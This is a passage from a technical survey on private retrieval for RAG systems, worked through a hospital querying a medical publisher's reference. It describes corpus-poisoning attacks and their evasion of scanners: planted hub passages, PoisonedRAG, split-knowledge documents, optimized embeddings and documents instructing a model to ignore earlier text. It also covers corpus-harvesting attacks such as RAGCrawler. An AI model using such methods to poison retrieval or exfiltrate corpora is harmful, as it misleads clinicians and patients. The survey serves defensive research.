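The provider can also count how often each passage appears in search results, and for which questions. An attacker who wants to reach many users may plant a hub, an item whose embedding lies close to those of many unrelated queries. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) cites an image-search experiment in which attackers used 100 random queries to build one hub, which was then the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test queries.

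Their detector runs a large number of queries and measures how far each item's count lies above the median. It scales the gap by the median absolute deviation, which a few extreme hubs can't distort much. It also sorts the queries into *n* topics and computes

spread = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n

where each p is the share of an item's appearances that came from one topic. The spread is 0 if they all came from the same topic and 1 if they came equally from every topic. An entry on dialysis doses should score low, and a hub built to reach everyone should score close to 1.

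The detector caught 90 percent of the planted hubs when it could flag only 0.2 percent of a collection, and all of them when it could flag 0.4 percent. For the medical reference, those limits would be 600 and 1,200 passages to review. The overall count could miss hubs aimed at a single subject, but a separate scan of each subject found them.

The detector can use the centers of document clusters and randomly chosen documents as queries, adding users' real queries when they are available. The publisher could therefore run it on its own machines even if every customer used PIR. It would still miss patterns that appear only in real use, such as an obscure passage that suddenly appears in 50 searches a day. Clinicians would fetch the altered dosing entry about as often as before, so retrieval counts probably wouldn't expose it, but the publisher could use them to judge how urgently to correct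 the mistake.

### Applying rules to each user

A publisher may sell one hospital only cardiology content, or restrict a draft guideline to reviewers. To enforce such a rule, it needs to know who is asking and which passage they will receive. Xu and colleagues list two RAG systems that enforce access rules. *AC-RAG* checks whether the user may see the retrieved material, and *Retrieval Pivot* repeats the check at each step of a search through linked records.

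Goyal (2023), in *Private Information Retrieval with Access Control*, states that PIR gives any user access to any record and that conventional permission checks are "fundamentally incompatible" with it. Goyal's framework, Pirac, adds access control to PIR without revealing which record the user wants. With about a million records of 4 kilobytes each, Pirac multiplied the server's computation by 2.6 for single-server PIR and by 3.1 for multi-server PIR.

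Other researchers have rebuilt related controls. Abdolmaleki, Blümel and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Quantum Access Control with Application to Secure Data Retrieval*, worked on a way for servers to confirm that a client is authorized without seeing its request, meant to resist quantum computers. Henry, Olumofin and Goldberg's scheme in *Practical PIR for Electronic Commerce* lets customers buy records at different prices without revealing which record they bought or what it cost. All of these controls attach a rule to a record in advance. Enforcing a rule about the question itself, such as refusing searches for a lethal dose, still requires someone to read the question.

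### Spotting a client that copies the corpus

A customer could harvest the reference a few passages at a time and resell it. *Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called RAGCrawler that does this with ordinary-sounding questions. It stores the facts from each answer in a graph and looks for gaps. If the graph contains fixes for two software faults but none for a third, its next question is about the third. Within 1,000 questions, it caused the target systems to retrieve an average of 66.8 percent of their documents.

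Yao and colleagues also used a language model to judge the intent of each question, and it flagged 1.07 percent as suspicious. They argue that the malicious pattern lies in the whole sequence of questions. The publisher would need a record of one customer's requests over days or weeks to see it. Qi and colleagues found the same weakness in a filter that judged queries one at a time. It blocked most attacks that used explicit requests for the chatbot to repeat its documents, but failed against one that used normal questions.

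Another approach is to plant marker strings in retrieved documents and look for them in the chatbot's output, as in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026). The publisher can't use it here because the hospital runs the model and the publisher never sees the answer.

Private retrieval can make harvesting much easier. RAGCrawler had to work from a model's answers, but the hospital receives the passages themselves. In the square-grid version of PIR, a dishonest client could keep all 548 passages in each reply instead of one, and copy the whole reference in 548 requests. With client preprocessing, the client receives the entire corpus before its first query. Neither form of copying violates PIR's guarantees, because the standard definition, as given in *Aspire* (2026), assumes a public database.

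Designers can add limits on retrieval. In P2RAG, the system that splits documents between two servers, a dishonest user could set the similarity threshold so low that every document passes. Ming and colleagues therefore have the servers compare the hidden number of matches with a fixed maximum. The servers also verify that the user fetches only documents that passed, without either server learning which ones those are. These checks limit each request, but they don't reveal whether a user is copying the corpus over many requests.

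### What survives in each design

The table compares the checks under an anonymous relay, Hua and colleagues' noisy-query protocol, PIR over a corpus that the provider can read, and a corpus encrypted or split so that its host can't read it.

| Check | Information needed | Anonymous queries | Noisy queries | PIR, readable corpus | Corpus encrypted against its host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the returned text | Text of the selected passages | Survives | Survives for single passages | Lost at delivery; stored text remains readable | Lost |
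| Compare passage with question | Passage and question | Survives | Approximate topic only | Lost | Lost |
| Notice unusual fetches | Results of many queries | Survives | Partly survives, using shortlists | Lost; simulated queries still work | Lost, except where the access pattern leaks |
| Apply per-user rules | User and passage | Lost unless the user logs in | Survives | Lost in ordinary form; cryptography can restore it | Lost in ordinary form; cryptography can restore it |
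| Spot a harvesting client | One client's fetches over time | Lost unless requests can be linked | Partly survives | Request counts only | Request counts, plus caps in some designs |

With a relay, the publisher can still run the first three checks, but the other two require knowing who is making the requests, which the publisher knows only if the hospital logs in. Without a login, the publisher might notice that someone is working through the whole corpus, but it couldn't tell who.

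Under the noisy-query protocol, the provider can still read the shortlisted passages and knows which account is asking, so it can remove suspicious or forbidden passages before encrypting the shortlist. It can't compare the few passages the client finally opens with one another, but it can count how often each passage is shortlisted. Hubs would probably still stand out, since Habler and colleagues' detector adds noise to queries and checks whether suspected hubs keep appearing. However, they used the noise to expose hubs and didn't test the larger amounts that strong privacy would require.

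For PIR, most of the entries follow from the definition. *Aspire* states it for any two record numbers i and j, in roughly this form:

|Pr[A(query for i) = 1] − Pr[A(query for j) = 1]| ≤ ε

Here A is any test the provider could feasibly run on a query, and ε is a tiny number, different from the ε of 64 in the noisy protocol. Suppose A is an alarm that outputs 1 to flag a fetch of the altered dosing entry. If it goes off for 1 percent of harmless fetches, it can go off for at most 1 percent plus ε of fetches of the altered entry, so it is almost no better than an alarm that ignores the request.

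Combining the requests behind one question doesn't help the publisher work out what was asked. For PILLAR, the keyword system, Nguyen and colleagues prove that the server receives a fixed number of PIR queries per question and can't distinguish them from queries for random rows. This guarantee doesn't cover the account name or the time of each request, so the publisher can still limit how many requests a hospital makes. A hospital that sends 500 requests a day and gets ten passages each time could copy the reference in 60 days. The publisher couldn't distinguish this from clinicians making 500 requests a day to look up the same common drugs.

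Goyal directly states that the provider loses permission checks, and *SPIDER* (2026) says more generally that private access may conflict with a service's monitoring, abuse prevention and business model. The losses for filtering, comparison and counting follow from the definition. *SPIDER* describes a form of PIR that works with an unmodified server offering ordinary read access, so a provider could lose these checks without agreeing to it.

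A host that can't read the corpus can't filter it, but it may see more of the access pattern than a PIR server does. *Spruce* (2026), a system for searching an encrypted corpus, pads every document to the same length and fetches the text by PIR, but its search still reveals part of the access pattern. From such a leak, a host could notice that searches access one encrypted item unusually often and ask the data owner to inspect it. The owner can also still control who reads the corpus. *Outsourced Private Information Retrieval with Pricing and Access Control* describes a scheme that enforces a price and permissions for each record, even while the owner is offline.

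### Who bears the loss

Except in designs such as Pisces and GoldenRetriever, the hospital has both the question and the plaintext passages, so it can run a filter or comparison itself. The loss therefore affects the publisher and customers that rely on the publisher's screening. A large hospital with its own security staff may hardly notice, but a small clinic may have nobody to do the screening instead.

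The hospital can't see what the publisher's other customers retrieve, as the publisher could if it saw their queries. Microsoft (2025) connects Prompt Shields to a security product so that staff can see detections throughout an organization. A hospital could do the same for its own departments, but it wouldn't know that 40 other hospitals had started receiving the same odd passage. If someone later discovers that a passage is false, it is also harder to find the hospitals that received it without a record of who fetched it.

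Few published defenses use behavior across queries so far. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of 64 attack papers pursue an effect across unknown future questions or gradually explored records, compared with two of 56 defense papers. Of those two, *DP-SynRAG* prepares a privacy-protected synthetic corpus in advance and doesn't need to watch queries, while *SEAL-Tag* combines evidence across a sequence of queries. Xu and colleagues want more defenses to use behavior across queries, because well-written planted text often looks normal. Query privacy would keep the provider from running such defenses, so the loss is likely to matter more in the future.

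### What a dishonest provider can no longer aim at

Query privacy also stops a dishonest provider from choosing which queries get false text. A publisher that reads each question could, for example, return a false passage only when a clinician mentions a competitor's drug and give everyone else the true text. Under PIR, it can't base its response on the question, so it has to alter the stored record. Everyone who fetches that record then gets the false text, including an inspector who fetches it in the same way.

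This protection follows from the definition above, and it has limits. The publisher could double the dose listed for dialysis patients without targeting a particular question, because the entry already reaches the patients it would harm. The publisher also usually knows which hospital is asking, so it could keep a separate, altered copy of the corpus for that hospital. With a relay, the publisher can instead target a question but not a known customer.

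Even with encrypted search, the publisher could also give a false passage an embedding that makes it rank highly only for a narrow range of questions. The encrypted scoring would then favor the passage for those questions, although the publisher would never learn that anyone had asked one. The publisher would have to prepare the passage in advance, and anyone who asked a similar question could receive it.

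Hiding the query doesn't guarantee that the answer is genuine. *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (2026) treats query privacy and result integrity as separate requirements. In its protocol, the client verifies the server's reply before decrypting it, because a malicious server may learn something about the query by watching how the client reacts to a corrupted reply.

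## How much can be caught by scanning the corpus before any query?

In most PIR designs, the publisher can still read all 300,000 passages, so it can check each one when an editor or an outside feed submits it, and hold back anything suspicious. This doesn't reduce the privacy of clinicians' queries, because the scan uses only the documents.

The publisher also runs a scan only once, instead of at every question. *CleanBase* reports tests in which a standard retriever took 8.4 seconds per question. TrustRAG, which filters search results, took 19.9 seconds, and ReliabilityRAG, which writes a separate answer from each retrieved document and compares the answers, took 162.9 seconds.

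### Looking for groups of similar documents

CleanBase scans the corpus before any query, using only the documents and an embedding model, which can differ from the one the search uses. Attackers often plant several documents about one question so that they fill most of the top results. Because these documents all have to match the same question, they tend to resemble one another more than genuine documents do, and CleanBase uses this similarity to detect them. The scan has three steps.

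1. CleanBase computes an embedding for every document and links each document to the ten with the highest cosine similarity.
2. It samples half of the links at random and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their similarity scores. It then keeps only the links that score above μ + 2.5σ. With a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.08, for example, the cutoff would be 0.90.
3. It looks for cliques, which are groups of at least three documents that all link to one another, and flags every document in them.

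Without the second step, CleanBase flagged more than 99 percent of genuine documents, because a document's nearest neighbors are often neighbors of each other too.

The tests covered nine attacks on six collections, which ranged from 5,183 to 5.4 million documents. Five attacks plant explicit instructions, such as an order to ignore earlier text and give a particular answer. The other four tailor the documents to the search or the model, and some of these contain no instruction. The researchers compared CleanBase with PromptGuard and DataSentinel, which check each document separately for injected instructions. The table gives averages over the six collections, with ranges across the attacks.

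| Scanner | Genuine documents flagged | Planted documents missed, open instructions | Planted documents missed, tailored attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanBase | 1.6–1.9% | 0–2.0% | 0–34.2% |
| PromptGuard | 27.9% | 0–0.1% | 3.8–44.8% |
| DataSentinel | 0.4% | 19.0–69.8% | 52.0–99.2% |

The PoisonedRAG attack plants five false passages per question. On one collection, removing the documents that CleanBase flagged cut the attack's success rate from 97 to 6 percent. CleanBase scanned 57,638 financial documents in one minute, while PromptGuard took 13 minutes and DataSentinel took more than ten hours.

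An attacker who knows about CleanBase can make the planted documents less alike. Let q be the chance that two documents planted for the same question keep their link. Three of them form a clique only if all three links survive. *CleanBase* proves an upper bound on the share of planted documents it misses, which is roughly

1 − q³

as long as unrelated documents don't crowd the planted ones out of each other's ten nearest neighbors. The bound is 27 percent when q is 0.9 and 88 percent when q is 0.5.

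In the tests, attackers who had a language model reword their documents raised the average miss rate to 20 percent. Attackers who knew the scanner's settings and optimized their documents to have different embeddings raised it to 96 percent. CleanBase reduced the success rate of this second attack only from 38.7 percent to 37.3 percent. The optimization did make the attack less effective, since the original version had succeeded 48.8 percent of the time against an undefended system.

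### What a 1 percent error rate means for 300,000 passages

Suppose a scanner wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine passages, which is about half of CleanBase's average. If the medical reference contains one payload, the expected number of false alarms is

0.01 × 299,999 ≈ 3,000

Suppose a corpus contains 300,000 genuine passages and one payload, and the scanner wrongly flags 1 percent of the genuine passages. Even if the scanner is certain to catch the payload, only one of about 3,001 flags is correct. At two minutes per passage, an editor would need about 100 hours to check them all. At CleanBase's false-positive rate of 1.9 percent, there would be about 5,700 false alarms. To reduce that to ten, the scanner could wrongly flag only one in 30,000 genuine passages.

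The publisher could skip the review and delete everything the scanner flags. *CleanBase* found that this barely affected answers to ordinary questions, because large collections tend to repeat facts. The researchers also wrote questions about documents that at least one of the three scanners had wrongly flagged. After CleanBase's deletions, the search found the right document for 85.0 percent of these questions, down from 93.8 percent. In an edited medical reference that states a maximum dose only once, deleting that entry would leave the clinician with no answer or a guess from the model.

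Ranking passages by how suspicious they look can reduce review work. Habler and colleagues ran their detector for hubs (items close to many unrelated queries) on a million web passages with nothing planted in them. The 1,000 most suspicious passages all scored below 10, while planted hubs in other collections had scored between 13 and 17. A reviewer who looked only at scores above 10 would have had no false alarms. But Habler and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss items that few queries retrieve, and few queries would retrieve a dosing entry for dialysis patients.

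Query privacy makes the review somewhat harder, because the publisher doesn't know which of the 3,000 flagged passages clinicians read and so can't review those first. The publisher could instead store a warning score with each passage, so that the client receives both and decides what to do.

### Attacks that need only one document

CleanBase can't detect an attack that uses fewer than three documents, because they can't form a clique. The altered dose is one such attack, since it changes a single existing entry. The scanner could flag that entry only if it happened to resemble other entries closely.

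Attackers who have to add a new document can also succeed with just one. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a single document for each target question. A small open model gave the attacker's answer to 82 percent of the questions on each of two Wikipedia collections and to 40 percent on a collection of web pages.

Even attacks that plant five documents may not need all five. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, repeated the PoisonedRAG attack and then gave the model one planted passage at a time. In 187 of the 188 cases where the full attack had produced the false answer, at least one passage could produce it alone. They counted any answer that contained the attacker's text, including answers that rejected it, so they somewhat overstate the danger.

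Extra copies still help an attacker get into the search results and outnumber genuine passages. On the financial collection, cutting the planted documents from five to two reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 42 to 29 percent. CleanBase therefore makes some attacks less reliable, but it doesn't protect the hospital from a single well-placed false document.

### When the harm lies in the combination

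In a split-knowledge attack, documents that look harmless individually mislead the model when a search returns them together. Dahal and Xiong (2026) define the attack in *TopoGuard* and give an example about Boeing. One passage says that the company's main facilities are in Seattle, and another calls Seattle a center of drug trafficking. A model given both may connect Boeing with the drug trade, although neither passage does.

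A scanner that scores each document separately can't detect harm that arises only when two passages are combined. Passage A gets the same score whether or not passage B is in the corpus, so if both pass individually, they also pass as a pair. A stricter threshold could catch A, but it would also flag A where it does no harm, along with many ordinary passages like it.

Dahal and Xiong also tested whether existing filters would do better if they read all the retrieved text at once. They used two versions of LlamaGuard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and a small general-purpose model prompted to look for split-knowledge attacks. On 10,000 simulated attacks, these filters scored an attack as more suspicious than a harmless set of passages 50 to 58 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. However, LlamaGuard wasn't built to find false associations, and a stronger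 model might do better.

Estimates of how well such attacks work differ widely. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits each false claim between two planted passages. One attaches the false answer to a different subject, and the other says that this subject and the one in the question are the same. With eight other passages in the results, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the false answer for 83 to 90 percent of questions, depending on the collection. Without optimized endings that made the planted passages sound authoritative, the rate was 40 to 66 percent. Zhang and colleagues could also try up to 25 variations per question against the live system.

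In *Prevented is Not Protected*, the attacker planted one passage meant to mislead only in combination with a genuine one. Dahal and Xiong got the false answer in 27 of 311 cases, and only seven of those required both passages. In 17 others, the planted passage was enough by itself. A 70-billion-parameter model produced no cases that required both, whereas Zhang and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable to their attack. Both results could be right, because Zhang and colleagues controlled and optimized both halves of the claim. For now, a single false passage looks like an easier way to attack the hospital than a claim split across two passages.

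An attacker can also put less of the false claim in each document. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) used five documents in which, by default, only about a fifth of the text supported the claim. Some only supplied context that made the claim plausible, and one briefly stated it. The attack became more effective as the search returned more of these documents. CleanBase might catch it, because all five documents are about the same question and share its key terms. CleanBase couldn't catch the two-document attack in *InceptionRAG*, because two documents don't make a clique.

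### Checking how retrieved passages relate

TopoGuard, Dahal and Xiong's proposed defense, looks for retrieved text that splits into poorly connected groups. In their main tests, it takes six sentences, three from each of two documents, and links each sentence to the four most similar ones. Each link is weighted by cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero. The sentences behind a genuine answer should form one well-connected graph because they share people, places or topics, while sentences from a split-knowledge attack should form two groups with weak links between them.

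The basic version measures this with λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's normalized Laplacian, a matrix built from the link weights. It is 0 if the graph splits into separate pieces and grows as the connections between them get stronger. The suspicion score is

s = 1 − min(λ₂, 1)

If the two documents had nothing in common, every link between them would have weight 0, so λ₂ would be 0 and the score would be 1. If all six sentences were equally similar and each linked to every other, λ₂ would be 1.2 and the score would be 0.

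Dahal and Xiong set the threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless sets. On HotpotQA, whose questions require two documents, the basic version of TopoGuard caught 26.6 percent of attacks. A version that measures how neatly the graph divides into communities caught 35.1 percent, and the older LlamaGuard caught 1.5 percent. On MuSiQue, whose questions require two to four steps, TopoGuard's versions caught only 5.5 to 7.3 percent, because genuine answers also combine distant topics. The clinician's question poses a similar problem because it involves a blood thinner, dialysis and an antifungal drug.

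These figures come from simulated attacks in which Dahal and Xiong replaced one of the two genuine documents with a loosely related one. When the replacement was on the same topic, every version of TopoGuard caught less than 2 percent of the attacks. A false dose in an entry about the right drug is on the same topic as the genuine passages, so TopoGuard would probably miss it too.

TopoGuard builds a new graph from each query's results, so it needs the retrieved set. A publisher that uses PIR doesn't have that set, but the hospital does and could run the check. The publisher can't test every combination in advance, since 300,000 passages make about 45 billion pairs, and most searches return more than two passages. It could run TopoGuard on the results of made-up queries, much as Habler and colleagues do in their search for hubs. This wouldn't reduce query privacy, but it could find only the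 combinations that those queries retrieve.

### When the corpus changes between scans

A scan covers only the text that existed when it ran. Zhurekbay and colleagues list several kinds of content that can change outside the RAG operator's control, including Wikipedia pages, company wikis and material imported from other firms. If the publisher scans every Sunday night, an attacker who edits a passage on Monday morning has almost a week before the next scan. The publisher can close this gap by keeping new text out of the live corpus until it passes the scan, but urgent safety corrections would then have to wait too.

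Even after a scan, some systems can't control the text the client reads. Tiptoe returns web addresses, so a page may change between the scan and when the client opens it. The hospital also has to trust that the publisher delivers the version it scanned, unless a digest or proof shows that the two match.

Scanning new text in small batches can miss attacks that build up slowly. If someone submitted three similar documents in three different weeks, no batch would contain the clique they form. The publisher therefore has to compare each new document with the whole corpus. CleanBase is designed to clean a collection before anyone uses it, and Habler and colleagues leave flagging hubs as they enter the index to future work.

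Frequent updates also help, because most passages stay the same. If the publisher changes 600 passages in a week, a scanner that checks only those and wrongly flags 1 percent produces about six false alarms instead of 3,000. The publisher can also compare each passage with its previous version, which would show that someone had doubled the maximum dose.

This comparison can't show whether the new number is wrong, since corrections change doses too. But a second editor could check every changed dose against its source, probably with a reasonable amount of work. For the hospital's main problem, this simple procedure looks more useful than either CleanBase or TopoGuard, though it assumes that the earlier version was correct and that the publisher is honest.

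### When only the owner can read the corpus

In PRAG and P2RAG, where the host can't read the documents, the data owner has to scan them before encrypting them or splitting them between servers. A hospital that stores its clinical notes this way could run CleanBase on its own machines, because the scanner needs no information from the host.

Encrypted storage can still protect documents from later tampering. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Feng and Yang, 2025) describes a system that encrypts a user's private passages and their embeddings before storing them. For the public part of the corpus, it stores a keyed checksum with each entry and rejects any entry that no longer matches. The system would reject an entry if an attacker without the key changed a dose in it. If the dose was already wrong when the administrator added the entry, the system would accept it because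 the checksum would match.

Scanning before upload is harder when several organizations share one encrypted store, because each can read and scan only its own documents. An attacker could evade a scan for cliques of similar documents by getting one into each of three hospitals' uploads. Encryption also makes it harder to use better detectors as they come out. A publisher can rescan a readable corpus at any time, but the owner of an encrypted one has to keep a readable copy or download and decrypt everything first.

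## What can a proof about the corpus guarantee?

A clean scan helps the hospital only if the publisher delivers the text it scanned. Ordinary PIR doesn't ensure this, because it assumes the server follows the protocol. A malicious server can choose what the client receives without knowing which record the client wants.

In the four-record example, the records were 6, 15, 3 and 12, and the client asked for the third. Suppose the server replaces every record with 9 before doing the arithmetic:

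9·Enc(0) + 9·Enc(0) + 9·Enc(1) + 9·Enc(0) = Enc(9)

The client decrypts 9 and has no reason to doubt it. It would have received 9 whichever record it requested. A dishonest server in the two-server scheme has less control, but it can still change the result. Server A should have returned 1010. If it flips the first bit and returns 0010, the client computes 0010 XOR 1001 = 1011 instead of 0011.

### Why it isn't enough to sign each passage

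One remedy is for the publisher's editors to sign every passage and for the hospital to check the signature on each passage it fetches. A Merkle tree does the same job with one digest for the whole corpus. The publisher hashes each passage into a short digest, then hashes the digests in pairs, repeating this until a single digest, the root, remains. To prove that a passage belongs to the tree, the publisher attaches the neighboring digests along the path to the root. For 300,000 passages, that is 19 digests, or about 600 bytes.

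Both methods expose a forged passage, but they also give a malicious server a way to learn what the client asked for.

1. The server guesses that the hospital will fetch the entry on the blood thinner and dialysis.
2. It spoils the signature on that entry and leaves every other passage alone.
3. It answers the encrypted query as usual.
4. The hospital's software finds a bad signature only if it fetched that entry. If it then retries, shows an error or complains, the server learns that its guess was right.

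This is a selective-failure attack. The server can also corrupt half the corpus at once and learn which half the hospital wanted. If the software retries automatically, the server can corrupt a smaller set after each failure to narrow the search. Falk, Mishra and Shtepel (2024) point out in *Malicious Security Comes (almost) for Free in Private Information Retrieval* that a client that notices the corruption can't complain without revealing the query.

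The server can also swap two signed passages or send an old one unless each signature covers the passage's position and the version of the corpus. If the editors lowered a maximum dose last year, for example, the earlier entry would still carry a valid signature.

### Authenticated PIR

*Authenticated private information retrieval* (Colombo, Nikitin and colleagues, 2023) defines a form of PIR that prevents both forgery and selective failure. The client either gets the genuine record or rejects the answer, and the servers learn nothing about the query even if they find out whether the client rejected. This only works if a dishonest answer fails no matter which record the client wanted.

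With several servers, a Merkle tree is enough when combined with the right kind of PIR. Each server attaches the proofs to its records and sends the client the root, and the client stops if the roots differ. In the XOR scheme, a dishonest server can only add a fixed error to the result. It can't aim the error at one record, so the proof fails whichever record the client was fetching. This works as long as at least one server is honest. On a directory of 3.5 million encryption keys, a lookup took 1.11 seconds with authentication and 1.10 seconds without. On other databases, authenticated lookups took up to 2.9 times as long as unauthenticated ones.

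With a single server, the client needs a digest from somewhere else to compare the answer with. One of Colombo and colleagues' single-server schemes stores bits x₁ to x_N and uses public values h₁ to h_N from a mathematical group in which exponents are very hard to recover. The digest is

d = h₁^x₁ · h₂^x₂ · … · h_N^x_N

To fetch bit i, the client picks two secret random numbers, r and t. It sends h_j^r for every other position j, and h_i^(r+t) for position i. The server can't tell which value is the odd one out. It raises each value to the power of the matching bit and multiplies the results, which gives

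a = d^r · h_i^(t·x_i)

The client divides by d^r. The result is 1 if the bit is 0 and h_i^t if the bit is 1, and the client rejects anything else. If the server changes bit 7, the division leaves a stray power of h₇. The client then rejects the answer whether it wanted bit 7 or any other bit, so the server can't learn from the rejection which bit the client wanted.

This protection requires a lot of computation. Colombo and colleagues' fastest single-server scheme needed 30 to 100 times as much as SimplePIR, a fast scheme without authentication. The scheme shown here took more than an hour to fetch one bit from a 1-gibibyte database. The basic single-server schemes also handle only one-bit records, and the researchers left efficient retrieval of longer records to later work.

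### When the publisher makes a dishonest digest

Colombo and colleagues assume that the client gets an honest digest. That makes sense if an editorial office owns the corpus and rents a server from someone else. In the hospital's case, the publisher owns the corpus and runs the server, so a malicious publisher could tamper with the digest as well.

*Fully Malicious Authenticated PIR* (Dietz and Tessaro, 2024) shows that this brings back the selective-failure attack. The publisher builds the digest as though position 1 held a 2 rather than a 0 or 1. A client that asks for the bit at position 1 gets h₁^(2t) and rejects it. For every other position, the division gives a valid value and the client accepts.

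Dietz and Tessaro propose that the client test the digest first. The client sends queries that each add up a random selection of positions, and checks that every sum lies between 0 and the total number of positions. The server can't distinguish these from ordinary queries. Each successful test halves the remaining doubt about privacy, so 20 tests reduce it to about one in a million. Dietz and Tessaro estimate that 80 tests on a database of 4 gibibytes would take about 260 mebibytes of traffic. If many clients share a digest and can complain publicly, even one test each might deter cheating, because roughly half the clients would detect it.

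*VeriSimplePIR* (de Castro and Lee, 2024) also removes the need for an honest digest and is much faster in daily use. During setup, the client and the server produce a proof that the client can reuse for later queries. Queries then need 1.1 to 1.5 times the traffic of SimplePIR. The client has to repeat the setup whenever it rejects an answer, even if the cause was a software bug or faulty hardware. It also has to store over 1 gibibyte of data for an 8-gibibyte database. *Verifiable PIR with Small Client Storage* (Rathee, Lee and Popa, 2025) cuts this to 512 kibibytes but reduces the server's throughput by a factor of 2.5.

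Falk and colleagues show how to convert any PIR scheme into one that resists a malicious server. The server encodes the corpus with an error-correcting code, so the client can reconstruct a passage from many sets of points. The client fetches several random sets and uses one random point from each as a test. It rejects the answer if any test point has an invalid Merkle proof. The test points are equally random whichever passage the client wants, so a rejection doesn't reveal the choice.

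All these schemes assume that some computation is too hard for the server. Ke, Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Authenticated PIR*, try to avoid that assumption by using several servers. They argue that if the client almost never accepts a wrong record, the scheme also resists selective failure with no extra overhead. They reason that a server already knows whether it answered honestly, so a rejection gives it no new information.

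As stated, their theorem is too broad. Suppose three servers each send the whole database, and the client compares only the three copies of the entry it wants. The servers receive no query, and the client never accepts a wrong entry if one server is honest. But if a server corrupts one entry and the client rejects the answer, the server learns that the client wanted that entry. Signing each passage fails for the same reason. The argument works only if the client also rejects dishonest answers that leave the wanted entry intact, so anyone who relies on the theorem should check that the client does this in their particular scheme.

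### Searching privately and checking the result

Authenticated PIR proves that a client who requested passage 4,711 received the genuine passage, but not that this passage was the best match for the question. In a system like Tiptoe, where the server computes encrypted similarity scores, a malicious server could falsify the scores so that the client retrieves a genuine but misleading passage.

The protocol in *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* covers both steps. The provider stores the embeddings as a matrix A, with one row per passage, and the text as a second matrix D, and publishes a digest of each. Each request takes two rounds.

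1. **Encrypted scoring.** The client encrypts the question's embedding x and sends it. The provider multiplies A by the encrypted embedding and returns the encrypted scores with a proof that it used the committed A.
2. **Local choice.** The client checks the proof. If it's valid, the client decrypts the scores and picks the passage i with the highest one.
3. **Encrypted fetch.** The client requests passage i from D by PIR, using a one-hot vector encrypted with a new key. The provider returns the encrypted passage with a second proof.
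4. **Reading.** The client checks the second proof, and only then decrypts the passage.

The provider scores every passage, so its search, unlike Tiptoe's, can't miss a relevant passage in a neighboring cluster. To retrieve five passages, the client sends five one-hot vectors in the second round. The provider can cover all five with a single proof, so the wait barely increases.

Checking the proof before decrypting the scores prevents one way of leaking information about the question. A malicious provider can alter the encrypted scores so that they decrypt to nonsense only for certain questions. If the client decrypted first and retried whenever it saw nonsense, the retry would reveal something about the question to the provider. If the client checks the proof first, its reaction depends only on whether the proof is valid, which the provider already knows. Later reactions can still leak information,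 for example if a content filter rejects the decrypted passage and the client visibly asks for another.

The proofs come from *Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data* (Tremblay Thibault, Walter and Zhang, 2026) and were designed for multiplying a known matrix by an encrypted vector. The method represents the committed matrix as a polynomial and reduces the claim that the whole product is right to a claim about the polynomial's value at one random point. A provider that used a different matrix would almost certainly get that value wrong. Proving the value takes more than 95 percent of the server's time.

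### Three bits per number

To make the encrypted arithmetic practical, the protocol rounds each number in an embedding to a few bits. With three bits, every number becomes an integer from −3 to 3. The protocol excludes the largest 1 percent of values when setting the scale, and maps them to 3 or −3. If the scale runs to 0.06, a value of 0.045 becomes 2 and a value of 0.1 becomes 3.

Fewer bits help because they leave more room for the encryption's random error. For embeddings of 1,024 numbers with b bits each, the largest error the client can tolerate, σ, is given by

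log₂ σ ≈ 46.8 − 3b

Each extra bit makes the tolerable error eight times smaller. Smaller errors make the encryption easier to break unless the provider switches to larger ciphertexts. At the smaller ciphertext size, two bits meet the usual security target, but three fall just short.

The researchers tested how the rounding affects search and answers. With three bits, five of six embedding models lost 1 to 3 percent of their search quality on two biomedical collections. The sixth lost 6 percent on one of the collections. On 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, three of the five models tested kept at least 98.4 percent of their ability to put a relevant passage in the top five, and the other two kept 94.5 and 92.0 percent.

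Four language models then answered questions from the retrieved passages. With three bits, accuracy was statistically equivalent to that of the unrounded version, within 5 percentage points, in 30 of 32 combinations of language model, embedding model and task. With two bits, it fell significantly in 20 of the 32, by 3 to 9 points. Three bits therefore look sufficient for most embedding models, though not for every one on a large corpus. The larger ciphertexts also work for four to eight bits with the same measured overhead, so a provider whose embedding model is sensitive to rounding could use four.

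### What the proof costs

The researchers estimate that a curated clinical reference such as UpToDate would have 200,000 to 500,000 chunks of up to 1,536 bytes. At three bits, one private and verified query would take one to three minutes on a 48-core server. The hospital example's 300,000 two-kilobyte passages might need as many as 600,000 chunks, and a query over them would take a little over three minutes. A query over a million chunks took 5.4 minutes and cost 65 cents. For the 40 million abstracts in PubMed, the researchers estimate four to six hours.

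Most of this time goes to protecting against a malicious provider. In the first round on a collection of 7,510 chunks, at two bits, the multiplication took 15 milliseconds without a proof and 1.18 seconds with one, which the researchers report as a 77-fold slowdown. A hospital that trusts its publisher to follow the protocol could skip the proof and save nearly all of this time.

The researchers intend the protocol for requests where people already expect to wait, such as literature searches by medical librarians or preparation for a meeting about a cancer patient. A three-minute wait is fine for those requests but long for a clinician with a patient in the room. An assistant that searches several times before answering would multiply the delay.

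A design with two servers is much faster. *Practical and Verifiable Encrypted Vector Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriANN, which hides the query and also encrypts the search index. It groups similar embeddings into buckets, fetches the matching buckets privately and has the two servers jointly compute the top results without seeing them. The client checks the results with a single comparison against a published Merkle root. VeriANN takes seconds on corpora of around a million items, and its checks also cover selective failure. However, the hospital has to trust that the two servers don't collude. VeriANN also returns passage identifiers, so the client still needs an authenticated way to fetch the text.

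### Proving a search that the provider can see

Other systems prove that the provider ran the search correctly but don't hide the query from it. Their zero-knowledge proofs keep the provider's corpus secret. A publisher might want this if customers doubt its results but it doesn't want to show them its index.

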